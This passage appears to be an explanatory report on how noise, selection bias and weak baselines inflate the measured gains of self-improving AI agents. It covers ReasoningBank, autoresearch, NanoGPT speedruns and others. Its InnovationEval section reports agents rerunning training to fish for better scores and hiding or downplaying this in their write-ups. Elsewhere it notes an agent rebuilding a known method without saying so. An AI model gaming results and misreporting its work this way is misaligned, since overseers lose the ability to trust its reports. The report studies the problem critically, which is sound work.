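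Note-taking usually made the results vary more from run to run. The three benchmarks cover 12 subject areas, which gives 24 comparisons for the two agents. The standard deviation across runs rose in 17 of them, fell in five and stayed the same in two. On 180 tasks involving the software platform GitLab, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without notes and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. The widest gap for any agent was 10.4 points, on a set of only 48 tasks.

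Luck accumulates through the agent's notes. When a map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated the distance between two places with a formula for distances on a sphere. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the agent recorded the trick as a lesson. The earlier in a run the agent recorded the trick, the more often it went on to use it instead of the site's route planner.

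ReasoningBank raised the average score on WebArena, one of the three benchmarks, from 54.8 to 56.3 per cent when the tasks were in their published order. This gain of 1.5 points had a p-value of 0.23, so a difference at least that large would occur nearly a quarter of the time if ReasoningBank had no effect. The published order runs roughly from easy to hard. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the gain became a loss of 4.5 points.

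These findings need the same scrutiny as a positive result. A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very rough, and the true value could plausibly be half the estimate or six times as large, so the individual comparisons mean little, although their general direction is suggestive. The p-value of 0.23 doesn't show that note-taking is useless, since three runs could easily miss a gain of 1.5 points. The loss under shuffling is better supported, because it is three times as large and appeared in both shuffled orders the team tried. However, these agents save notes without checking whether they help, whereas SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine test each new version before building on it. That testing should filter out some of the bad luck, so their results may vary less between runs of the whole loop.

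Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, repeated a small improvement loop often enough to measure the spread of its results well. In each run, they gave a coding agent a working program that trains a model to predict whether a US flight will leave late. The agent could run up to 40 experiments to improve the program, so the loop improves a training program and not the agent itself. The researchers scored the final version on a million unseen flights. The score is the chance that the model ranks a late flight above a punctual one, and the starting program scored 0.7148.

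The main experiment ran six pairings of agent and language model 52 times each. Retraining a finished program from scratch changed its score by only about 0.0002, and the limited number of test flights added an uncertainty of about 0.0005. Repeating the agent's whole run gave a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, about 50 times the effect of retraining. These figures leave out ten runs that broke the rules on using data. Retraining one finished program many times therefore doesn't show how consistent the agent's work is.

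The averages of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095, less than the standard deviation within a typical pairing. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two pairings that shared a model, using three runs from each, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28 to 44 per cent of all possible draws. Every run that followed the rules beat the starting program, so a few runs were enough to show that the agents improved it, but far too few to show which agent improved it most.

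### How many runs a comparison needs

A standard rule gives the number of runs for a fair comparison. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs, δ the size of the gain that the experimenter wants to be able to detect, and n the number of runs for each of the two versions, or "arms". Then

n ≈ 16σ²/δ².

This gives 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level, so the experiment will show a statistically significant difference four times out of five if the true gain is δ, and one time in 20 if there is no gain.

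The 16 comes from a short calculation. The difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To be significant at the 5 per cent level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To reach significance 80 per cent of the time, the true gain δ must be another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.8 in all. Setting δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², and people round the 15.7 up to 16.

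If the spread is 2 points and the gain is 1.5 points, the rule gives 16 × 2²/1.5², or about 28 runs per arm. Because the gain is squared, halving it quadruples the number of runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training a model to reason in Greek, reports that it would have needed about 11 seeds per arm to confirm its largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm an effect about half that size, 3.2 points.

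The table applies the rule to some of the results above. The spread for ReasoningBank is an estimate worked back from the p-value.

| Comparison | Gain | Standard deviation between runs | Runs needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine against its starting agent, on Polyglot | 26.7 points | 2.3 points | fewer than 1 |
| ReasoningBank against the same agent without notes | 1.5 points | about 1.3 points | 12 |
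| A larger model against a smaller one, on the flight task | 0.0091 | 0.0104 | 21 |
| The two most different agents on the smaller model, on the flight task | 0.0039 | 0.0104 | 113 |

With their median spread of 1.2 points, Shen and colleagues suggest about 15 seeds to detect a one-point effect and four to detect a two-point effect, fewer than the 23 and six given by the rule above. Their published formula, (2σ/δ)², would give only about six seeds for the one-point effect. It accounts for chance variation in only one of the two averages, so it is unreliable for comparing two methods.

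The right value of σ depends on the claim. A claim that one finished agent beats another needs the spread from rerunning those two agents, while a claim that a self-improvement method produces better agents needs the spread from repeating the whole loop. A hundred tests of one finished agent can establish its score precisely, but they count as one run of the method that produced it. For instance, Recursive's ten-seed average for the public NanoChat solution measures how well that solution works, not how reliably a search would find one as good.

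Many papers don't report enough to apply the rule. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes RuHarness, which revises an agent's scaffold together with the criteria for diagnosing its failures. On held-out tasks, it beat the best rival method by an average of 4.5 points with one language model and 5.3 with another. The main comparison reports one percentage per method and no measure of spread. Confirming the 4.5-point lead would take three or four runs per arm if repeated runs of the loop have a standard deviation of 2 points, but 20 per arm if the standard deviation is 5 points.

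Teams do not repeat their loops more often mainly because of the money and time required. Twenty-eight runs in each of two arms makes 56 runs. These would cost $392,000 at SICA's price of about $7,000 a run, and would take more than two years one after another at the Darwin Gödel Machine's two weeks per SWE-bench run. Repetition is practical on cheaper tasks. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports ten independent runs of a 15-iteration loop for each set of values it compared, on each of six tasks. Ten runs per arm are enough to detect a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations.

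Large effects need far fewer runs. When a gain is at least three times the spread, the rule requires at most two runs per arm, though a team needs at least three or four to estimate the spread at all. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on Polyglot is well over three times the spread. Its SWE-bench gain and SICA's each come from a single run of the loop, but both are several times larger than the variation expected from rerunning the agents. Chance variation between agent runs therefore probably does not explain either gain, although a single run of the loop cannot show how large a gain the method usually produces. These calculations also assume that each score is a fresh measurement, which is false when a team reports the best of many versions.

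Whether gains compound is harder to test, because the experimenter has to compare two improvers that may both work well. AIDE²'s ignition test found almost no difference between its two improvers, but it had only three runs per arm. For that many runs, the rule puts the smallest detectable difference at 2.3 standard deviations, but the true threshold is nearer three because the experimenter must also estimate the spread from the same runs. The test could easily have missed an evolved agent that was a moderately better improver than the human-built one.

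## What happens when an agent keeps the best of hundreds of trials?

An improvement loop tries many changes and reports the one that scores best. Some of that score is usually luck, so the score overstates how good the change is. Statisticians call this selection bias. It grows with the number of trials, and it arises even when each measurement is unbiased.

### Why the best score is too high

The imaginary puzzle agent solves 40 of 100 puzzles on average, with a standard deviation of about five. Suppose it tries 100 worthless changes to its scaffold and tests each changed version once. Most versions will score between 35 and 45, but there is about a 90 per cent chance that at least one will score around 50 or higher. On average, the best of the 100 will score 52 or 53, about 2.5 standard deviations above 40. Its expected score on a new test is still 40, so a team that reported only the best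 score would claim a gain of about 12 points from a change that does nothing.

Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, give the general formula. If scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation s, the expected best of n scores is

μ + s × cₙ,

where cₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.14 for 700. Selection bias therefore grows quickly over the first few trials and slowly after that.

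Picard, in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, showed the effect by trying up to 10,000 seeds on a standard image-recognition task, changing only the seed. Accuracy varied little between seeds, but it was still easy to find one that did much better than average. According to a passage quoted in *Optimal Seeds* (2021), the best and worst seeds differed by close to 2 per cent in accuracy, which is more than computer vision researchers commonly treat as significant. With that many seeds, the best and worst should be nearly eight standard deviations apart, so a typical seed was only about a quarter of a percentage point from the average.

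Real loops try both useful and useless changes. Suppose the true effects of the changes vary around zero with standard deviation τ, and luck adds noise with standard deviation σ to each score. If both follow bell curves, the winner's gain on a retest will be, on average, τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the gain first measured. If σ is twice τ, that fraction is one fifth. The winner of 100 trials then shows a gain of about 2.8σ, five times its real gain of about 0.56σ, although the agent was still right to keep the change.

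The same arithmetic gives a rough upper limit on selection bias in two of the main experiments. SICA's 53 per cent on SWE-bench was its best score in 15 iterations. If luck has a standard deviation of 4.7 points on those 50 tasks, the best of 15 equally good agents would score about 8 points too high, but SICA's score rose by 36. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tested 80 new agents on up to 200 tasks each, selection would add about 6 points, and the score rose by 30. Selection therefore explains only a small part of either gain.

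### What a keep-if-better rule does to the progress curve

Many loops keep a change only if it scores better than the best version so far. A plot of the best score therefore never falls, whatever the agent does.

If no change has any effect, all the scores come from the same distribution, and the latest score is as likely as any earlier one to be the highest. The first change has a one in two chance of beating the starting version, the second has a one in three chance of beating both earlier scores, the third has a one in four chance of beating all three, and so on. Adding up these chances gives the number of changes the rule will accept by luck, on average.

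| Worthless changes tried | Best score, in standard deviations above the average | Changes accepted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 700 | 3.1 | 6.1 |

If luck alone decided which changes were accepted, nearly half of those accepted in the first 100 trials would come in the first ten. The curve of the best score so far would climb steeply and then flatten, as it would if the agent had made the easy discoveries first and the hard ones later. AIDE²'s main run accepted seven of 99 rewrites, not far above the four expected from luck. That count is weak evidence that the agent improved, and the evidence that it did comes from the held-out benchmarks.

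A best score inflated by luck also makes the loop reject good changes. If that score is 2.5 standard deviations too high, a real improvement of one standard deviation has only about a 7 per cent chance of beating it.

The remedy takes much less compute than the search. The experimenters run the first and last versions several times each, with seeds that the loop never used, and compare the averages. With ten runs of each, the difference has a standard error of 0.45 standard deviations. A gain of 2.5 standard deviations would shrink to near zero if it came entirely from luck, but would still stand out clearly if it were real.

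This comparison measures the combined effect of all the accepted changes, so it doesn't show which of them help. If the new runs use the same test data, some selection bias also remains, because the loop may have picked changes that suit those data. The experimenters also have to report the average of the new runs, whatever it is. If they retest ten finalists and publish the highest score, they reintroduce the bias.

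### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, the source of the NanoChat benchmark that Recursive used. The agent edits a single file, which contains a small language model, its optimiser and its training loop. After each five-minute training run, the agent keeps the edit only if the error falls on validation text, which the model has not trained on. Code in a separate file measures the error, and the agent has instructions not to edit that file. The blogger adlrocha writes in *Auto-research* that the agent can run 12 experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight.

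Karpathy published a plot of an early session with each accepted change labelled. A commenter in simonpure's Hacker News thread pointed out that the last "kept improvement" on the plot was a change of random seed, from 42 to 137. A new seed cannot make a training method better. The agent had drawn another result from the same distribution and kept it because it happened to score better.

The accepted seed shows that, by the end of that session, at least one of the agent's remaining gains was no larger than a change of seed can produce. When the next session tried seed 137 again, it did not help, and neither did a learning-rate warm-up that had earlier looked useful. The training program fixes the seed, but this does not prevent chance gains. Any edit to the code changes how the same random numbers affect training, so an edit can improve the result just because it happens to suit seed 42.

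Other changes held up better. The next session started with several earlier discoveries, such as a halved batch size and a deeper model, and produced gains from changing the initial weights and applying weight decay (a gentle pull of the weights towards zero) to more of the model. The error fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte, or 2.8 per cent. VentureBeat reported that one user asked whether anyone would notice a difference of that size. Another asked whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set, since an agent that chooses among hundreds of versions on the same text will favour those that suit the text's quirks. Unlike rerunning with new seeds, testing on new text can fix that problem.

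Recursive later supplied part of a fresh-seed comparison. Its ten-seed average for the best public solution to the same problem was 0.9372, compared with 0.9979 at the start of Karpathy's session. The comparison is loose because a faster machine can do more training within the five-minute limit. Still, a gap of 0.06 with a ten-seed average suggests that agents working on this program, with some human help, found large real gains as well as spurious ones.

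Karpathy's best-known result came from a longer run, in which an agent worked on a 12-layer model for about two days. According to *AutoResearch* (2026), an online guide to the project, the agent made about 700 changes and found about 20 that lowered the validation error. If all 700 had been worthless and the agent had compared each with the best score so far, about six would have looked like improvements by luck alone. Twenty is far more than six, but the number expected from luck depends on how the run was organised. Seven separate sessions of 100 trials, each with a newly measured starting score, would produce about 29 acceptances by luck alone.

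The test on a larger model is much better evidence. According to gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*, Karpathy applied the roughly 20 changes together to a 24-layer model. Training a model to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, then took 1.80 hours instead of 2.02, about 11 per cent less.

The agent chose its changes by their scores on the smaller model, so testing them on the larger one resembles a held-out test. A change that only suited one seed at 12 layers would not be expected to help at 24. The result is therefore evidence that the bundle contains real improvements that do not depend on one particular depth.

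The 11 per cent gain at 24 layers does not show that all 20 changes help. Five of them could account for the whole gain while the other 15 do nothing or do slight harm. Karpathy found that the changes were additive, meaning that their benefits did not cancel out. That would be informative if he had measured each change again, because gains inflated by luck would add up to more than the changes achieve together. But in the loop's own records, successive gains always add up to the total, because each is measured from the last recorded score. Repeated runs at 24 layers, with and without the changes, would also be required to judge how precise the 11 per cent figure is.

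According to Fortune (2026), some critics said that Karpathy had mostly rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated search for good models and training settings that large AI companies have used for years. In the Hacker News thread, Karpathy responded to a similar point by saying that an agent can rewrite code arbitrarily and choose each experiment based on the previous one, although he agreed that many of its changes tuned existing settings. Selection bias affects both kinds of search equally. If an agent has better ideas, a larger share of its changes will truly help, but part of the best trial's score will still be due to luck.

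### When people pick the best run

Selection can also happen after the loops have finished. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 autonomous runs in which 18 language models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. It ranks each of the 18 by its best validated result. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, closing 81.7 per cent of the gap between the starting point and the human record, and Claude Opus 5 came second with 53.6 per cent.

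Validating a result guards against a lucky score for one program, but not against a lucky run of the agent. With an average of eight or nine runs per model, the best run would typically be about 1.4 standard deviations above the average. Models with more or longer runs also have more chances to find a good result. Fable 5's best run took 8.7 days and Opus 5's took 2.9. After 24 hours, the two runs were much closer than at the end, having closed about 41 and 35 per cent of the gap, respectively. The ranking shows the best result each model has achieved, which matters to anyone who can make many attempts and use the best, but forecasting the result of one more run requires the average.

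### A good program can flatter the idea behind it

Research agents usually describe an accepted change as an idea, such as "stop training earlier", but they have tested only one program that implements it. Ning and colleagues measured how much of a winning program's gain remains when an agent reimplements the idea from scratch.

The researchers worked with tables of data, where a program has to sort each row into the right category, and started from a standard method called gradient boosting. For each task they wrote four "cards", each of which fixed one idea but left the details of the code open. A language model then wrote many separate programs for each card by two routes. In the "bounded" route it had four calls and tight limits, and in the "agentic" route it worked in a session where it could read and edit files. The whole project covered 3,048 attempts on 31 tasks.

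The researchers compared winning programs with new ones on 18 of the tasks, as a secondary test planned in advance. They scored five programs per card on one part of the data, chose the card with the best average, and kept its highest-scoring program. They then scored that program and twelve new programs for the same card on another part of the data.

| Average gain in accuracy over the starting method, in percentage points | Bounded | Agentic |
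|---|---|---|
| Selected program, on the data used to select it | about 0.7 | about 1.5 |
| Selected program, on other data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| New programs for the same idea, on other data | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The drop from the top row to the middle one is mostly selection bias, though the programs also had slightly more training data in the final test. The further drop to the bottom row occurs because some programs for a card are better than others. The selected program remained better than its replacements on data that had played no part in choosing it, so its advantage was not just luck. More generally, a program that beat the others on one part of the data tended to beat them on another. Someone who reuses the selected code can expect most of the gain in the middle row, while someone who reads about the idea and writes new code can expect a fifth of that gain on the bounded route and less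 than half on the agentic one.

Extra seeds would not have revealed this, because between 69 and 83 per cent of the finished programs had exactly the same accuracy with all three seeds, while different programs for the same card typically varied by about one percentage point. One typical card had twelve programs that scored between 86.25 and 87.50 per cent, a difference of two correct answers on its 160 test items.

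The averages depend heavily on a few tasks. On the median task, the selected program beat the new ones by only 0.03 points on the bounded route and 0.02 on the agentic one. The average advantage stayed positive whichever single task the researchers removed. But when they counted only programs that a language model judged faithful to the card, removing one task cut the agentic advantage from 0.33 points to 0.01. Their primary tests also found no clear evidence that averaging several programs per idea leads to better choices. The study used one family of language models and four kinds of idea, so although it shows that the gap between a program and its idea can be large, it doesn't establish how large the gap usually is.

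### Agents that profit from noise

In the examples so far, the agents benefited from luck without trying to, but in InnovationEval, an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI, they sought it out. The evaluation tests whether an agent can invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that its language model has never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat. Neither had internet access. They had to carry out the whole project, from thinking of an idea to analysing the results and deciding when to stop.

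Neither agent came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the paper's gain, apparently by copying techniques Sol already had access to. The method also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

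Both agents nevertheless overstated their results. When progress stalled, they repeated nearly identical training runs and used the higher scores. The best of ten such runs of a useless method will, on average, score about 1.5 standard deviations too high. The transcripts show that both agents recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measures. Sol's write-up did not mention them. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, though they cannot tell how much of it was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

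A reader with only the write-ups could not have corrected for the selection, because the correction depends on the number of runs. Both write-ups also described their methods at length as if they were new, although the methods had little effect and drew on existing work.

Knowing the SDPO method did not solve the task either. The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without saying so. Fable 5.1 began to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but the model still fell short of the published score. Owen and Bye conclude that agents have trouble both finding and implementing ideas, though they add that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have.

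InnovationEval used one target paper and a small number of runs, so 15 per cent is a rough figure, and another paper might have produced a very different one. The choice of target also works against the agents. SDPO is a published success that its inventors, their colleagues and the wider field had already selected from many ideas that failed, and its reported gain may include some selection bias. A typical human researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours and one attempt might not match SDPO either, and a fair comparison would need to measure that. The finding that the write-ups were misleading is more reliable than the 15 per cent figure, because it is based on the transcripts rather than on a small difference between noisy scores.

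## Was the baseline tuned as hard as the agent's version?

A research agent's gain can hold up on new seeds and fresh test data and still be weak evidence of the agent's ability, because the version it started from may have been easy to beat. Suppose someone wrote the puzzle agent's first scaffold in an afternoon, and a research agent then used 100 trials to raise the scaffold's true score from 40 to 52. A person who spent 100 trials adjusting the prompt's wording and the time limit might have reached 50. In that case, only two of the twelve points came from the research agent's better ideas, and ordinary tuning would have produced the other ten.

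Experimenters can separate the two with a matched-budget control, in which an ordinary method gets the same starting point, number of trials and computing time as the agent. If the agent improves training programs, the control might be random search or a standard tuning program. If the agent rewrites scaffolds, the control might be the best of many scaffolds that the same language model writes from scratch.

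### Weak baselines in earlier research

Reported gains in machine learning have several times shrunk or disappeared under fairer comparisons. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tuned old and new language models with the same automated search. The LSTM, a design from the 1990s, beat newer models that had reportedly surpassed it. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim retested methods that teach a model which images are alike. Under equal conditions, newer methods were only slightly better than older ones, despite years of reported progress. The closest precedent for today's research agents is neural architecture search, in which a program designs neural networks. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found that random search did at least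 as well as ENAS, one of the leading methods.

A more recent case concerns optimisers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its weights. The standard one is AdamW, and many papers have claimed that a rival trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten rivals equally hard, adjusting one setting at a time until no further change helped. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimiser twice as fast as that recipe might therefore have been no better than AdamW with a well-tuned learning rate.

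No rival optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and on the largest models tested, with 1.2 billion parameters, the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. Some of the new optimisers were better, but by much less than their inventors had reported. Giving both optimisers in a comparison the same settings would not have been fair either, because Lion, for example, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW worked best with 0.1.

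Improvement loops are especially prone to this error because every trial tunes the agent's version but not the baseline, unless the experimenters add a control.

### Ordinary search on Karpathy's task

Karpathy's autoresearch, in which an agent edits a small training program, is well suited to this control because each trial takes only five minutes. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods on it. The researchers gave each method 24 hours of training time and repeated every search with three seeds. Some methods could only adjust 14 settings that the researchers had extracted from the program, such as its depth, batch size and learning rates. Others let a language model rewrite the code freely.

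| Method | What it could change | Best error, in bits per byte (average and standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | – | about 0.991 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | any of the code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| Tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Centaur, a hybrid of ordinary search and Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |

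TPE is a standard tuning method from 2011 that estimates which regions of the search space produce good scores and samples more from them. It achieved all of the agent's gain by adjusting 14 settings, while random search achieved about a quarter of it. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code-editing agents still fall short of the best classical methods, but for Opus 4.6 the gap is 0.0002, a small fraction of the run-to-run variation, so the result is better described as a tie. The comparison favored the agents by excluding the language models' thinking time from the 24 hours, but it also favored the classical methods because a person had chosen sensible ranges for the 14 settings.

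The hybrid did best. An ordinary search method chose most of the trials, and a language model chose about 30 per cent of them using the information the search had gathered so far. This suggests that language models contain useful information about training that a tuning program has to discover by trial and error, even though an agent working alone gained no advantage from it here.

Newer models and a wider set of goals produced a different ranking. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) started from a similar program and set nine separate targets, such as the smallest model or the least memory, with a minimum standard for the model's quality. Each search could run up to 100 experiments. TPE came last, behind all six agent scaffolds running on Claude Opus 5. It shrank the model from 50.3 million parameters to 26.4 million, while the agents reduced it to between 13.2 and 17.8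 million. One of the agents' methods was to reuse a layer's weights at several depths, which none of TPE's settings allowed.

The researchers report one search per method and target, but a twofold difference in model size is too large to be due to chance. When changes to a program's structure help meet a target, agents can find gains that a search over a fixed list of settings cannot. The two studies differ in both their language models and their targets, so they don't show how much each difference contributed to the agents' better results.

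The same experiment also compared elaborate scaffolds with a plain one, Sequential Search, which keeps one program, tries one change at a time and keeps a record of what has failed. Sequential Search ranked second with both Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, ahead of several systems that use populations of programs or trees of hypotheses. AutoScientists, a team of agents, ranked first with Opus 5 but fifth out of six with GPT-6 Astra, where it used only about 30 of its 100 experiments on average. A research agent's success on such tasks may therefore depend more on its language model than on its scaffold.

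### Asking the same model many times

Code-evolution systems, which have a language model revise and combine earlier programs, need a control that leaves out the evolution. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* tested two. One sampled many programs independently from the model and kept the best. The other showed the model earlier programs that had run successfully, chosen at random regardless of score.

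On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method per problem, the independent samples matched or beat the evolution system ShinkaEvolve on four, and the random-selection method did so on six. Two of those six were ties, and ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so this is closer to a draw than a win. But on ten hard optimisation problems, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. The team had adjusted some settings in ShinkaEvolve's favour, and one of ShinkaEvolve's developers helped with the runs.

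Readers can also mistake people's contributions to the set-up for a method's skill at searching. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for packing circles into a square contains expert hints about good arrangements. The system found its known best result in all three runs with those hints, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, all the methods lowered a mathematical bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem by hand so that the search covered a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482.

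*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) disputes part of this, reporting that the two simple methods do worse than the evolution systems on the three domains it tested. But the method it proposes is also simple and is competitive with the elaborate systems, so the dispute is mainly about which simple baseline to use.

The same control would work for the Self-Improving Coding Agent. Experimenters could ask Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 15 independent rewrites of the original scaffold, one for each iteration of the loop, test each on the same tasks and keep the best. If the best rewrite also scored close to 53 per cent on SWE-bench, building on earlier versions would have added little. Neither that project nor the Darwin Gödel Machine reported such a run.

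### Retries, notes and the cost of testing

A fair comparison also has to use the same language model throughout, because Ye and colleagues found that a newer model without memory can match older agents that have it. In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) reimplemented six existing methods and ran them on the same models as their own method, RSEA. An RSEA agent uses its past attempts to write itself a strategy, a list of skills and a set of procedures. It adopts a rewrite of these as its final version only if the rewrite does better on a separate set of tasks.

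The main test was ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. A plain agent succeeded 64.6 per cent of the time and RSEA 69.3 per cent, with a p-value of 0.015. A paper with only that comparison would have reported a significant gain from self-improvement, but the plain agent reached 76.4 per cent when it could reflect on a failure and try the task again. Retries require extra computation on every task, so it is fairest to compare the agents when both have them. RSEA with retries reached 79.4 per cent, three points ahead of the plain agent with retries, with a p-value of 0.09. On the three other benchmarks, RSEA and the plain agent were statistically indistinguishable. RSEA may well have a small advantage on ALFWorld, but retries raised the success rate more than the self-written advice did.

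Another way to make budgets comparable is to count all the tokens (pieces of text that language models read and write) the loop uses. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) counted the tokens agents used both to improve themselves and to do their tasks. Three of the methods they tested, Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI, propose changes to an agent's scaffold or skills and rerun earlier tasks to check them. The simple baseline only keeps a note of at most 2,048 tokens, which the model revises after every four tasks based on its failures, without testing the revisions.

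The note-keeper matched or beat the accuracy of all three methods across two language models and two benchmarks, while using 66 to 71 per cent fewer tokens on average. Testing accounted for 75 to 94 per cent of the tokens the three methods used for self-improvement. In one setting, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest versions it already had and 182 million on the 89 tasks themselves.

Cost differences that large are unlikely to be due to luck. The accuracy results are much less certain because each method ran only once per setting. In one setting, the note-keeper's lead over Meta-Harness, 78.7 per cent to 77.5, is a single task out of 89. The design may also have handicapped the elaborate methods. Meta-Harness and EvoSkill judged each change on only the two or four most recent tasks, too few to tell a good change from a lucky one. The streams of tasks were also short, so an expensive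 improvement had little time to recoup its cost.

The note-keeper is itself a simple self-improving agent. It beat an agent that never changed by an average of 4.7 percentage points while using only 3.6 per cent more tokens. The results are therefore evidence against token-heavy searches over scaffolds, not against learning from experience. They also show a trade-off, since repeated testing helps keep a loop from mistaking luck for improvement but is also why the loop uses so many tokens.

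### When the baseline is the code as shipped

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) fixed the computing budget with unusual care. The benchmark, released in August, consists of ten research repositories, each with a different method of training or modifying a model. An agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the method. The researchers then run the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent cannot use. The baseline is the repository's own code, run with the same hardware, time limit and evaluator.

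The researchers scored all ten tasks on a common scale, giving a model with no relevant knowledge 0, the repository's own method 0.1 and a perfect result 1. Six AI systems at various levels of reasoning effort made 290 attempts, with an average score of 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent scored below 0.1, meaning it did worse than the repository's own method or produced no usable model.

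The average can mislead because a failure can lose at most 0.1 while a success can gain up to 0.9, so a few large wins can pull it up. Two of the ten tasks supplied most of the gain, and without them the average is about 0.12. In one, a small language model had been learning to solve puzzles by trial and error. The best agents instead trained it on large numbers of generated puzzles with the right move labelled at every step, which raised its success rate from 17 per cent to 100. In the other, the repository's method removed weights from a finished model in a single pass, and some agents added a round of training to repair the damage. The repository's method and the agents' versions had the same 12 hours available, but only the agents' versions used the time for training.

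The 124 failures need similar care. If the researchers reran even an unchanged repository, it would score below its earlier result about half the time, and many of the failures were within a hundredth of the baseline.

Equal hardware and time also do not mean equal tuning. The agents had four hours to adapt each method to this particular GPU, time limit and type of score, and nobody did the same for the original code. A control giving TPE the same four hours would show how much of the gain was ordinary tuning. Without one, the agents' submissions give a rough indication. Of the 263 with changes that the researchers could classify, 141 altered only how the run was carried out, such as its length or learning rate, and these averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example by replacing the quantity that training minimises, and averaged 0.226. Without the puzzle task, the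 averages were 0.128 and 0.182. Stronger systems made the second kind of change more often, which accounts for some of the difference, but a search over settings seems unlikely to have found most of the larger gains.

### A baseline hardened by competition

The NanoGPT speedrun has a much tougher baseline, because anyone can submit a faster way to train its small language model and each new entry has to beat the current record. In April 2026 METR analysed the 77 records that 36 contributors had set since May 2024. Those records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

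Competition makes an easy win over this baseline less likely but does not rule one out. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stood near three minutes from January to July 2025. Contestants had already applied a long list of optimisations by then, yet the record fell by another 20 per cent in the next three months.

METR rated how original each record's main idea was, from shallow (such as changing a setting or upgrading a library) to breakthrough. Shallow and moderate ideas together produced about a 21-fold speed-up. Four records, set between late 2025 and early 2026, list an AI agent alongside a human contributor. Their changes included a faster kernel and a different learning-rate schedule, and METR rated none of their main ideas as deep. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human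 contestants had missed.

Four records are far too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. If half of all AI records contained a deep idea, a set of four would contain none about 6 per cent of the time. If only a fifth did, this would happen about 41 per cent of the time. METR found the four much like other recent records. It could not tell how closely people had directed the agents, how many attempts had failed or how much computing power the agents had used. The records show that agents helped to beat a well-tuned baseline, but not how the resources used compared with those needed for human work.

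The same problem affects later records. Recursive's time in June 2026 was just under 3 per cent faster than the previous best, which had improved by about 7 per cent since March.

A separate track of the competition counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the optimiser and a few related settings. According to *Prime Agent* (2026), a record there has to hold on average over eight seeds, which guards against lucky runs. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Codex and Claude Code worked on this track for two weeks up to mid-May, using about 14,000 GPU-hours for about 10,000 training runs. Claude Code cut the record from the human best of 2,990 steps to 2,930, an improvement of 2 per cent. Without knowing how many runs the human contestants needed, we can't tell whether the agent had a better search method or just tried more runs.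 METR (2026) raises the same problem with AI records in general, and adds that people are more likely to report successes.

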